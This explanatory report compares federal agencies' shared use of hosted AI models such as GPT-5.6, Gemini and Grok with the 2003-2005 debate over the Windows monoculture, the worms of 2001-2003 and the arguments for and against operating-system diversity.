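# Software monoculture and the SolarWinds compromise as precedents for government use of shared AI models

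## What government agencies share when they use the same AI model

US federal employees now use AI models from a handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, to draft text, search for information and write software. A grants officer in the health department and a supply sergeant in the army may use the same model, and if it has a flaw, both offices share that flaw. Security researchers call a population of computers or users a monoculture when most of its members depend on the same software and so share its flaws. The term comes from farming, where a single blight can destroy a whole field if every plant is the same variety.

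The long debate about software monocultures has mostly concerned desktop computers. With AI models, by contrast, the customer usually has no copy of the model and may reach it through several intermediary companies. How much two agencies share when both "use ChatGPT" depends on those arrangements.

### Weights, hosted access and fine-tuning

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random, and training on an enormous body of text adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Later rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Nobody can yet read the weights as a programmer reads source code, so a flaw in them may not show until the model does something wrong. Anyone who has the weights can run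 and study the model, which is one reason the leading companies keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to themselves and sell hosted access instead.

Under hosted access, the model stays on computers run by the vendor or by a cloud company under an agreement with the vendor. The agency sends text over a network and gets text back. Employees can type into a chat product, or the agency's own software can send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). In April 2026, OpenAI obtained clearance for both forms of access under FedRAMP, the federal government's security review for cloud services (OpenAI, 2026).

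Some developers publish their weights. The government has an agreement with one of them, Meta, for its open-source models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). An agency can run such a model on its own machines and keep it unchanged for as long as it likes.

Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on examples from one line of work, such as benefit claims or maintenance logs. It changes the model's weights slightly. Two agencies that fine-tune the same model for different jobs end up with different weights, but both versions probably keep many of the original model's behaviors, good and bad.

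Agencies often customise a model without changing its weights. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, employees build agents, which give a model standing instructions, files or tools for a repeated task. Employees deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the platform's first five months, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Google's Gemini was the only model family on the platform at that time, so all of those agents ran on it, whatever their task.

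### Five things that agencies may share

Agencies that use AI may share any of five layers: the weights, the serving software, the cloud, the connecting tools and the vendor's staff. The serving software receives requests, spreads them across specialised chips, runs the weights and returns the answers, often applying filters against forbidden uses. The cloud consists of the underlying data centres, networks and log-in systems.

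Agencies can share a model without sharing the software that runs it, as with Terra, one of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An agency can use Terra through OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT Enterprise. Since 24 August 2026 it can also use Terra through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies, in the regions of Amazon's cloud set aside for government work. There the model runs on Amazon's own serving software, Bedrock's inference engine, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). If one agency uses ChatGPT Enterprise and another uses Bedrock, a prompt worded to make Terra ignore its instructions has a good chance of working on both, unless one host's filters catch it. A bug in Amazon's engine would affect only the agency on Bedrock. Conversely, two agencies that run different companies' models on Bedrock share Amazon's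 software and buildings but no model weights.

Connecting tools link a model to other systems, such as a document store, a search engine or an e-mail system. Gemini launched on GenAI.mil with document retrieval and a link to Google Search, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the launch notice from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). These tools determine what a misled model can read and do, so a fault in one of them can matter more than a fault in the model.

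Agencies that use the same AI model also rely on the same vendor staff, who train the model, hold the credentials for the systems that store its weights, approve updates and answer support calls. Even an agency that pays for a separate government cloud gets its model from the same engineers as the vendor's other customers, so one stolen staff account could put many customers at risk.

Agencies that use the same model do not necessarily share data. OpenAI does not train its models on what ChatGPT Enterprise customers type or receive, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT keeps its data in its own environment and that this data is not used for training either. As long as OpenAI keeps to those terms, one agency's documents do not end up in weights that another agency uses. Changes to the model do pass from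 the vendor to the agencies.

Agencies with separate contracts may be using the same model without knowing it. When the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal for agencies to buy the search company Perplexity's product, it noted that the product also runs models from OpenAI and Anthropic (GSA 2025). An agency that bought Perplexity to avoid relying on ChatGPT might still be sending its questions to an OpenAI model. Agencies may also have AI they never ordered separately. GSA's purchasing guide, *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence", the term its website currently uses for AI), reminds buyers to check the tools and cloud platforms they already have.

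An attacker can interfere at any of the five layers. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker reaches a target by tampering with a product or service that the target accepts from a supplier. An agency with hosted access to a model accepts nearly everything from suppliers, sometimes from two or three at once.

### Many installed copies, or one service with many customers

Windows, the operating system at the centre of the older debate, is installed software. Microsoft writes it, but customers run their own copies on their own machines, with their own settings, so the copies differ. One office may install a patch the day it comes out while another takes six months, and a firewall protects some machines but not others. An attacker who finds a flaw in Windows still has to reach the machines that have it, either one by one or with a program that spreads by itself. A careful owner can also reduce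 the risk by testing updates before installing them or by unplugging the computer.

Customers of a hosted model connect to a service that the vendor or a cloud company runs. The model runs on many servers, but all the servers for one version use the same weights. When the vendor fixes a fault, customers get the fix without installing anything, and they have no outdated copies on their own machines for an attacker to find. A harmful change would reach them just as easily. Customers cannot examine the weights, and they can stay on an old version only while the vendor or cloud company still offers it.

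OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, and federal customers had it one day later, a company spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's August article *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. The existing FedRAMP authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise covered the model. That authorisation applies to the cloud service, so a vendor can put new weights into a service that has already passed its review.

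Even so, the government does not change models all at once. Nextgov/FCW reported that the Department of Health and Human Services, where all staff can use several of the GPT-5.6 models, got them only in late July. On 31 August the military version of ChatGPT still ran version 5.4 of Terra, with 5.6 due soon, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Ten days later OpenAI was already advertising a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to agencies. So for part of the summer, different parts of the government used different versions, much as they might have with Windows. Unlike with Windows, though, a vendor and a few administrators can decide when hundreds of thousands of people change versions.

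### Who uses what in late 2026

Agencies can buy AI through OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates one set of terms for the whole government. GSA announced an agreement with OpenAI on 6 August 2025 (GSA, 2025). It added Anthropic on 12 August, with an offer open to all three branches of government, and xAI's Grok on 25 September, which it described as the last frontier model to join the set. The table shows the offers GSA listed on 25 November 2026 and the models DefenseScoop found on GenAI.mil at the end of August.

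| Product | Company | Who may buy it | Offer ends | On GenAI.mil, 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal bodies | December 2028 | Yes, in a military version |
| Claude Enterprise | Anthropic | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal bodies | January 2029 | No |
| Gemini for Government | Google | Federal agencies | February 2027 | Yes |
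| Grok for Government Teams | xAI | Federal agencies | March 2027 | Yes, as Grok for Government |
| Enterprise Pro for Government | Perplexity | Federal agencies | March 2027 | No |

GSA estimates that the agreements have widened access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. OpenAI counted more than one million government employees with access to ChatGPT in September 2026, and estimated that about 23 million public employees, including state and local staff, were eligible under its new agreement. These figures are loose measures, because a person with access may never log in, and someone who logs in every day may only use the tool to edit e-mails. They don't measure how much work would stop or go wrong if one model failed.

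The Pentagon's figures come closer to measuring actual use. GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 to a workforce of about three million. DefenseScoop reported that within two months it had 1.1 million users and all but one of the military services had declared it their AI platform of choice. In June 2026 CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a separate tool for searching Pentagon policy, onto the platform. By 31 August the Department of War put the total number of users since launch at more than 1.7 million. In late September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a senior official's weekly figure that was higher than that total. Either the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok added several hundred thousand users within a month, or the officials were counting differently.

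All three models on the platform may handle sensitive but unclassified material. The Department of War says the military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The eight companies may not provide eight independent models, since Amazon's Bedrock service also runs OpenAI's models.

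Whether all this amounts to a monoculture depends on which layer of the system is considered. For almost nine months GenAI.mil offered only Gemini, which fits the definition exactly. It now offers models from three developers, and Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, that users can get "a first, second and third opinion". The extra opinions are most useful if the models make different mistakes. Users also reach all three through one portal, which remains a common point of failure however many models the Pentagon adds. Civilian agencies can also choose Claude, which a dispute over contract terms has kept off the Pentagon's platform, but their short list is otherwise much the same.

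The government has used frontier models on this scale for little more than a year, which is too short to show how badly sharing them could go wrong. Software has a longer record, and two episodes in it look especially similar. In 2003, seven security experts argued that dependence on one dominant operating system endangered national security, and other specialists answered that one well-run platform was safer than several badly run ones. In 2020, it emerged that Russian intelligence had gained access to federal agencies through a routine update from a single supplier, SolarWinds. Can we judge from these two episodes how dangerous it is for agencies to share an AI model?

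## The case against one dominant operating system

On 24 September 2003 the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade group, published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on the security risks of Microsoft's dominance in desktop software. Seven security specialists wrote it, led by Daniel Geer, then chief technology officer of the consultancy @stake. They argued that when nearly all computers run one operating system, a single attack can reach nearly all of them, and that governments should therefore treat Microsoft's market share as a security problem. Two years later, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer wrote that the seven had invented nothing and had only been the first to put the whole case in one place.

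The report's publisher, CCIA, was itself at odds with Microsoft. Bridis (2003), in *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*, reported for the Associated Press that CCIA's members included some of Microsoft's biggest rivals and that CCIA had funded the report. But Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, reported that the authors said they had taken no money from CCIA.

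Geer lost his job almost at once. @stake, which did consulting work for Microsoft, announced on 25 September that his employment had ended on the 23rd, the day before the report came out. On the 24th, however, he had introduced himself to reporters as an @stake employee. Both companies denied that Microsoft had asked for his removal. Geer told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that nobody would ever be able to find out whether it had. He also said that he had asked nine academics to sign the report and that all of them had found it "too hot". One of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, said he had other reasons; he was then an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft. The dismissal brought the report much publicity, but it has no bearing on whether the argument was sound.

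### Two kinds of attack that could endanger a country

Geer and colleagues began by arguing that anyone who could disrupt networked computers could disrupt the country, because by 2003 power stations, food distribution, air traffic control and banks all ran on them. They saw no need to wait for a catastrophe to prove it. Attackers could hijack other people's computers instead of buying their own. The number of networked computers was rising by about 50% a year, and new ones were faster than old ones. Geer and colleagues calculated that the computing power available to attackers would double every ten months if a constant fraction of these computers were open to hijacking. Most of the new machines were in homes and ordinary offices, where users knew little about security and, in the group's view, should not have to.

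In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) argued that only two kinds of attack could harm a whole nation. One is an attack on something unique and indispensable, such as the approach radar at Reagan National Airport, the GPS satellites or Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. Such targets are few and known in advance, so their operators can protect them with backups and several layers of defence. Geer thought protecting them depended mainly on whether the authorities would spend the money.

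The other kind is cascade failure, which spreads by itself because each compromised machine attacks others like it. Geer compared it to a forest fire and an epidemic. A cascade travels most easily when all the machines are alike, because the attacking program needs to know nothing about its next target except where to find it. Guarding a few important sites doesn't help much, because a cascade can start at any neglected desktop. *A Rubicon*, Geer's later essay for the Hoover Institution, names the same two classes of national risk and no others. An AI model that many agencies reach through one vendor's service is more like the GPS satellites than a building full of Windows machines, at least as long as one agency's use of it can't infect another's.

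### Why spare machines do not stop a cascade

Engineers usually protect a service by duplicating it. If an agency runs two identical servers, and each fails independently on one day in a hundred, both will be down on only one day in ten thousand. Geer and colleagues agreed that this works well against random faults. The spare is useless against a worm, a program that copies itself between machines without anyone's help, because a worm that infects the first server can infect the second through the same flaw. In *A Rubicon*, Geer went further, arguing that redundancy makes deliberate attacks worse because every spare is another copy of the flaw.

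The proposed remedy was to use a mix of operating systems. If a second server runs a different system from the first, an attacker needs another flaw to break into it, and a worm written for the first system cannot spread to it. Most of the benefit is collective. An office that stays with Windows is as vulnerable to a Windows worm as before, but the country still has working computers after an attack.

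In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, a debate with Microsoft's Scott Charney, Geer (2004) argued that a monoculture requires only that enough machines share a flaw, even if the machines are not identical. He added that people may not notice they have passed the dangerous level until afterwards. He was answering some critics who said Windows was not a monoculture because no two Windows computers had the same settings, patches and add-on software.

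Chris Wysopal, @stake's research director, raised a different objection with Fisher, which was that flaws in TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, affect every machine online, yet nobody had abandoned TCP/IP. Geer replied in the 2004 debate that shared rules are harmless as long as different programs carry them out, because a flaw in one program need not appear in the others. The danger returns when everyone relies on the same program to carry out the rules. He pointed to recent attacks on SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. Its underlying data format was so complicated that, by his account, virtually the whole world used a single piece of software to handle it. Buying equipment from several manufacturers would therefore have given little protection.

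### Lock-in, complexity and the number of flaws

According to the market researcher IDC, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software (software for personal computers) sold in the United States in 2002. Geer and colleagues attributed this to lock-in rather than free choice. Under lock-in, leaving a supplier is so difficult or expensive that customers stay even when they would prefer not to. Microsoft connected its applications to its operating system through complicated, undocumented interfaces that it could change at will, so competitors could not build replacements for individual parts. Customers' existing files also made switching hard. Anyone who had to exchange documents with users of Microsoft Office needed Office too, and Microsoft did not offer Office for Linux, the main free alternative to Windows.

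Lock-in keeps users on the same operating system even after a bad year of attacks. The authors feared that security features would become the next source of lock-in. Microsoft was developing "trusted computing", a way for machines to prove to each other that their software was genuine. An e-mail program with this feature might refuse to connect to any server but Microsoft's own, with virus protection as the justification.

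They also held that the tight connections made Windows too complex for anyone to secure. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones, and applied a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Four squared is 16 and six squared is 36, so they concluded that Windows would by default have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as other operating systems. This is the report's most striking number, but very little evidence supports it.

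The report reached this figure without counting any flaws. It cites only "consensus estimates" for the code sizes, and its one footnote to the conclusion leads to an article in *Wired*, offered as a sign that Microsoft knew of the problem. A similar calculation a few lines earlier contains an error, treating a 35% rise in code as multiplication by 1.35 but a 220% rise as multiplication by 2.2 instead of 3.2. Even if complexity does grow with the square of code size, the number of flaws may not. Two weeks before the report came out, Robert Dacey of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gave a House subcommittee estimates of up to 20 flaws per thousand lines of code and added that most flaws do not create a security hole (Dacey 2003, *Information Security*). At a constant rate per line, four to six times the code means four to six times the flaws. Windows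 may well have had more flaws than its rivals, but the monoculture argument doesn't depend on how many more, because one serious flaw is enough if nearly every machine has it.

Geer and colleagues had better evidence on patches, the software maker's fixes for known flaws. Microsoft had released 39 mandatory patches by 16 September 2003, roughly one every six days. Fixing one fault in a very large program often creates another, so careful organisations tested each patch before installing it. Many home users did not know how to patch or did not care to, and the operators of critical systems could not risk a patch that broke something, so known flaws remained on the least important machines and on some of the most important.

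### The worms of 2001 to 2003

By then, four large cascades had already happened in little more than two years. The table draws on *Code-Red* by Moore, Shannon and claffy, on *Inside the Slammer Worm* by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), and on Dacey's testimony for Nimda and Blaster.

| Worm | Date | Software with the flaw | Machines infected | Age of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | Microsoft's web server, IIS | More than 359,000 in under 14 hours | 23 days |
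| Nimda | September 2001 | Windows machines, through any of five flaws | Reportedly hundreds of thousands | About a month |
| Slammer | January 2003 | Microsoft's database software, SQL Server | At least 75,000, most within 10 minutes | Six months |
| Blaster | August 2003 | Windows itself | Reportedly more than 120,000 in 36 hours | 26 days |

Microsoft and GAO disagreed about how long a patch had been available when Nimda appeared. *Oral Statement of Scott Culp*, given on Microsoft's behalf, puts it at hundreds of days. Nimda could infect computers in several ways, so Culp and GAO may have been counting from different patches.

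Moore and colleagues found that Code Red mostly infected the computers of home users and small businesses, which fits the claim that the least skilled users faced the greatest danger. The worm could not infect routers, modems and printers, but some crashed or restarted when an infected computer sent them the worm's odd request. The estimated cost of Code Red and its successors was more than $2.6 billion.

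Slammer was the fastest of the four. It fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. An infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies, and any vulnerable machine that received one began to do the same. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of the machines it could infect. Many network operators were blocking it within an hour, which relieved the congestion but came too late to protect most of the vulnerable machines.

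Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone disabled data-entry terminals at the 911 emergency centre in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's network of cash machines. Airlines cancelled flights. Dacey told Congress that the worm had also entered a nuclear power plant's network and disrupted two important systems there. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited in July 2002, six months earlier, but according to press reports some of Microsoft's own computers still lacked it.

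Blaster and a variant also affected about 1,000 federal systems, according to Nextgov's *IT honchos call for better patching systems* (2003). A week after Blaster, another worm, Welchia, exploited the same vulnerability and tried to install the missing patch on the machines it infected. This created so much traffic that it clogged networks. Media reports said Welchia had reached parts of the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs.

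These episodes show that shared flaws make cascades possible and that cascades hurt bystanders. They give less support to the idea that market dominance is the cause. Geer and colleagues wrote that Nimda and Slammer had attacked millions of computers, but the researchers who tracked Slammer counted about 75,000 infected addresses. Even if the true total was much higher, it was a tiny part of the internet. A worm that tries addresses at random spreads at a speed proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. If half as many machines had been vulnerable, Slammer would have doubled about every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5, still much too fast for anyone to intervene. Moore and colleagues drew the same lesson and warned that worms could now spread effectively through less popular software. More diversity would have reduced the number of infected machines but might not have stopped the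 worm.

In the 2004 debate, Geer argued that prompt patching would not be enough, even though all four worms used flaws that Microsoft had already patched. If an attacker finds a flaw and keeps it secret, no patch exists, and in a monoculture nearly every computer has it. Choosing a monoculture is therefore a bet that no enemy knows of such a flaw. He mentioned Witty, a 2004 worm that attacked a security product. It appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw became public and started from more than a hundred machines at once, so somebody had probably prepared it in advance. In his 2003 essay, he had also worried about professional attackers who would not reveal themselves by releasing a worm. He thought constant amateur attacks gave them cover while they practised and waited.

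### How small a risk is enough

In his 2005 article Geer worked out how safe each computer in a large organisation would have to be if a single infection could bring down all of them. Let y be the number of machines and x the chance that any given machine catches an infection from outside during some period. One machine escapes with probability 1 − x. If infections strike independently, all of the machines escape with probability (1 − x)^y, so at least one infection gets in with probability 1 − (1 − x)^y. To find the risk that gives even odds of disaster, set that expression equal to one half and solve for x:

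x = 1 − 0.5^(1/y)

For an organisation with 5,000 machines, x is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200. For 100,000 machines, it is about 1 in 144,000. Because x is always close to 0.69 divided by the number of machines, y, an organisation twenty times as large needs each machine to be twenty times as safe. Geer applied this to web browsing at a time when there were about 25 million websites. If about 3,400 of them were infected and each of 5,000 employees visited one random site, the odds of losing the whole network would be roughly even. With 100,000 employees, about 175 infected sites would be enough.

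The formula assumes that machines are infected independently, which is odd for a monoculture, whose danger is that machines fail together. The same infected e-mail may reach everyone on the same morning, so infections come in clusters with longer quiet spells between them. The chance of at least one infection in a given period is therefore lower than the formula gives for the same average risk. The assumption that infections spread freely matters even more. Geer had in mind networks with what people in the field called a "soft chewy interior", where nothing stops an infection once it is inside. If an organisation has divided its network with internal barriers, an infected laptop may disable only the machines on one floor of the building.

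Geer's formula can also show how much a second operating system would help. Suppose the organisation with 5,000 machines and exactly even odds of infection moves half of them to another, equally risky system, and neither system's infections can spread to the other. The chance that something gets in somewhere is still 50%. But each half now has about a 29% chance of going down, and the chance of losing both in the same period falls from 50% to about 9%. A firewall between two halves that both ran Windows would achieve the same, provided that it held. The calculation therefore supports separating the machines, and using different operating systems is one of several ways to do that.

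Another estimate in the same article is ten times too high. Geer started from a report that attackers were adding 30,000 machines a day to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one controller. He assumed that a machine stayed infected for 100 days and that the world had 200 million PCs. He concluded that attackers controlled perhaps 15% of all desktops, though he remarked that the answer felt high. The correct result is 3 million machines, or 1.5%. Geer had written 30,000 as 30 × 10^4, which is 300,000.

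### A threshold of 43%

Geer's formula does not include market share, so it can't show how dominant a system must be before it becomes dangerous. In *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues at George Mason University tried to find out by simulation. They built an artificial network of 12,000 nodes in which most nodes had few links and a small number had very many, a pattern earlier researchers had found in the internet. They made a random 1% of the nodes vulnerable to an attack, let the attack spread among them and counted how many nodes it cut off from the rest. They repeated this with 2% of the nodes, 3% and so on up to 100%.

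The number of disconnected nodes rose steadily until 43% of nodes were vulnerable, then jumped sharply. Large parts of the network could no longer reach one another. The attack also cut off some nodes that were not vulnerable, because they had lost the neighbours that connected them. In a second run, the group made the best-connected nodes vulnerable first, and the network broke down at only about 17%. They warned against treating these figures as exact, since the results would vary with the shape of the network and the type of attack.

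People drew opposite conclusions from this work. Geer cited the 43% threshold in support of his case. He estimated that about 30% of the laptops at security conferences were Macs and another 35% ran Linux, which kept every system below the threshold and made the chance of a cascade among the participants roughly zero. Netcraft, a company that surveys the internet, reported that the George Mason team did not consider Windows a national threat. Windows ran on 97% of desktops, but desktops are at the edge of the network, and the team wrote that the core would keep running however many Windows machines failed, "even if there is nobody left to send traffic." Microsoft had 21% of web servers, which the team considered more critical than desktops.

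Geer and the George Mason team meant different things by failure. The simulation tests whether the surviving nodes can still reach each other. This is a sensible test for routers, which pass traffic between other machines, but when a desktop fails, everyone else stays connected. Geer therefore had little reason to apply the 43% to laptops. A working core is also little use to an agency whose own desktops have all gone down. The low share of web servers is not very reassuring either, given that Code Red had infected 359,000 machines through Microsoft's web server.

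The core of the internet had a different monoculture. Cisco made more than 80% of the world's routers, and in July 2003 it announced a flaw that let attackers shut them down. According to Dacey, Cisco told the government before it told the public, and federal officials gave agencies less than a week to report whether they had patched. Attackers tried to use the flaw, but by early September CERT/CC, the main centre for reports of attacks, knew of no successful ones. This fits Geer's view that skilled staff can protect the core if they concentrate on it. It was also an easier case than Slammer, because a router that has been shut down can't attack others.

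### The proposal to cap any system at half

Geer and colleagues wanted governments to forbid any operating system from running on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government, a rule they wrote "would moot monoculture risk". To make the rule workable, they would have forced Microsoft to publish the specifications of its main interfaces and to offer Office on Linux and Apple computers with the same features as on Windows. They saw little point in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, since that would leave customers with two monopolies. They also wanted users to be able to sue when security flaws harmed them, and they expected governments to set an example in their own purchasing.

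The paper gives no calculation for the 50% figure. It is higher than the threshold that the George Mason group found soon afterwards, and a worm like Slammer would have spread easily through half of a government's computers. The better argument for a cap is that the other half would still be working, but even that depends on how the systems are distributed. A government could obey the rule with some departments entirely on Windows and others entirely on Linux, and one worm could still bring down a whole department. Mixing the systems within every department would fix this, but each department would then have to maintain two systems, train staff for both and patch both on time.

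In the 2004 debate, Geer admitted that diversity would be neither cheap nor easy for anyone starting from a monoculture. The government did not try it. Geer noted in 2005 that the new Department of Homeland Security had more than 200,000 desktops, all running Microsoft software. A Microsoft spokesman had already complained to Fisher that the report left out the advantages of everyone using the same system.

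## The case for one well-defended platform

The specialists who responded to Geer and colleagues seldom denied that one flaw in Windows could hurt many people at once. But they doubted that buying other operating systems would help much, and thought organisations would be safer spending the same money on defending the system they already had. In *No clear answers on monoculture issues*, Whittaker (2003) agreed that a world in which a single attack can compromise every machine is undesirable, but he called it "naive" to treat monoculture as the main cause of the danger and eliminating it as the cure.

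### Whether all Windows computers are alike

Microsoft's Dave Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, objected to two phrases in the claim that networks running "essentially the same software" have a higher risk of "cascading failures". Two offices may both run Windows, but in different versions and with different settings, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other.

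The security consultant Marcus Ranum made the best-known version of this objection in his essay *The Myth of Monoculture*. Geer complained in 2004 that nearly everyone on the other side quoted it. Ranum wrote, "My system isn't just Windows." He said a jumble of default settings, patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus files protected his computer, and he saw no danger of a monoculture unless every computer had the same jumble. Ranum (2005), in a mailing list post titled *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, still called the whole concept "ridiculous".

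Geer insisted that a shared flaw was enough, and also cited the scanning company Qualys, which had found that the number of unpatched machines halves over a certain period, then halves again over the next, so some always remain. Much of the variety in patch levels therefore consists of machines that still lack a fix, so it offers little protection.

Readers commenting on Schneier's *Monocultures and Operating Systems* (2005) disagreed about how uniform companies' computers were. One, who installed software for a living, said no company he had worked for ran only one or two operating systems. Another answered that 95% of the machines at his large company were of two types, one for servers and one for desktops.

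Ranum did persuade Bruce Schneier, one of the report's authors. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier noted that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Some of the others had up-to-date antivirus software, some were inside locked-down networks, and many differed in other ways. Even so, Blaster infected more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month, according to *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*. Differences between Windows machines explain why worms miss most of them, but the worms of 2001 to 2003 still did a great deal of damage through the machines they infected.

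### What a single platform saves

Aucsmith also made an economic argument in his reply to Geer in *Monoculture*. He wrote that businesses standardise to cut the cost of buying, running and maintaining computers, and that security is only one of the costs they have to weigh. A firm that has developed its own applications would need versions of them for each additional platform. He compared this with airlines, which do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. In response to Geer's biological analogy, he argued that living things vary in many ways but share much of their basic chemistry, such as the Krebs cycle, which cells use to get energy from food. He thought computers could likewise have varied defences and standard interfaces.

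Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, used Southwest Airlines as an example when he debated Geer at the USENIX technical conference in Boston on 30 June 2004. Southwest flew only Boeing 737s, so any of its pilots and mechanics could work on any of its planes. It accepted the risk that the whole airline would stop if regulators grounded the 737. Charney said that companies that buy from one vendor can similarly install patches more easily and spend less on training (Krazit, 2004, *Usenix*). Easier patching improves security as well as saving money, since all four of the large worms of 2001 to 2003 exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched.

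Geer allowed that Southwest was probably tough rather than brittle, but said the airline was making a bet. The comparison also leaves out deliberate attackers, since nobody is searching for a defect in the 737 to ground every plane on a day they choose. It leaves out harm to others too, since a grounded Southwest plane does not damage other airlines' planes, whereas an infected computer attacks other people's computers.

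Most buyers who compared the costs stayed with Microsoft. After Slammer disrupted Continental Airlines in 2003, its director of information security, Andre Gold, seriously considered a second platform. He told eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) that the decision came down to economics, because each system would need its own specialists. A security executive at a financial institution said he could not spend his whole budget on diversifying and have nothing left to secure the systems. The federal government made the same choice. According to the Associated Press' *Expert: Microsoft dominance poses security threat* (2004), Steven Cooper, the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security, told a House subcommittee in October 2003 that his department would probably use more Linux and Unix as a precaution. However, its desktops stayed with Microsoft.

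About two weeks after the CCIA report came out, *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* (Olavsrud, 2003) reported a related argument from Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research. He argued that an organisation with several operating systems has the security problems of all of them. To show that the alternatives were not safe either, he noted that 16 of the previous year's 29 advisories from CERT, the emergency response centre, involved Linux or other open-source products. The advisories do show that the alternatives had flaws, but Geer had never said otherwise, and he told Olavsrud's publication that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad".

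*Diversity*, a blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, answers the cost argument. It concedes that a mixed network is more complex, needs more training and may not work together as smoothly, but says that planning or money can solve all of these problems and can't so easily solve those of a monoculture. That is a fair reply for an organisation with money to spare, but one with a fixed budget has to take the money from something else, quite possibly from patching.

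Ranum's argument also conflicts with Charney's, because the savings Charney describes depend on machines being alike, which reduces the protection Ranum attributes to their differences. An organisation that gives every computer the same settings and patches them all on the same night gains the savings but loses much of the accidental variety. Anyone arguing for a single platform therefore can't count both advantages in full, and good management is the more dependable of the two.

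### Who bears the risk of a popular product

Charney also accused the report of advocating "forced diversity" when the market should decide which products succeed, according to eWeek's *Security experts debate danger of computing monoculture*. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, had already examined whether the market would decide well. In February 2004, on his blog Freedom to Tinker, he called the extra risk that comes with a popular product the "monoculture penalty". A common product spreads infections faster and attracts more attackers.

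Buyers who are free to choose will take this security penalty into account. If it is high enough, some will avoid the popular product, and no monoculture will form. But buyers also want software that works with everyone else's, which makes a popular product more valuable. Felten accepted that this compatibility might be worth more than the lost security, in which case a monoculture would be the efficient result.

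He saw three reasons for doubt. A monoculture is often also a monopoly, and monopolists tend to behave less efficiently than firms with competitors. Researchers might find a way to keep the compatibility without the shared risk. And each person who adopts the popular product raises the risk for everyone else who uses it. Economists call this an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision.

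Suppose 1,000 offices use a product, and each new customer makes it a slightly better target for attackers, which costs every existing customer one dollar a year. Another office would gain $500 a year by adopting it, after allowing for the attacks it would suffer. It will adopt the product, and the other offices will lose a total of $1,000 a year. They have no practical way to pay the newcomer to stay away.

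Felten's analysis weakens the evidence from Continental and the others. They chose Windows after weighing their own costs, but that does not show their choices were best for the internet as a whole. *Risks of Monoculture* describes the result as a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would gain from more diversity but each individual has reasons to join the majority. Geer made the same complaint to Charney. He said that some people will never patch, and that he minded their infections only because they cause trouble for everybody else.

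A single agency choosing software is in the position of Felten's newcomer, but a central buyer for the whole government is not, because the other agencies it puts at risk are its own customers.

### Whether a second operating system would stop an attacker

Crispin Cowan, chief scientist at the security company Immunix, stated the technical objection to diversity a month before the CCIA report appeared. In *Re: Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, Cowan (2003) warned readers of the Bugtraq mailing list not to confuse security with fault tolerance. Faults occur at random, so two different systems will seldom fail together. But an intelligent adversary chooses what to attack, and can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. The defender also has to spend about twice as much to run two, so diversity gives neither side an advantage.

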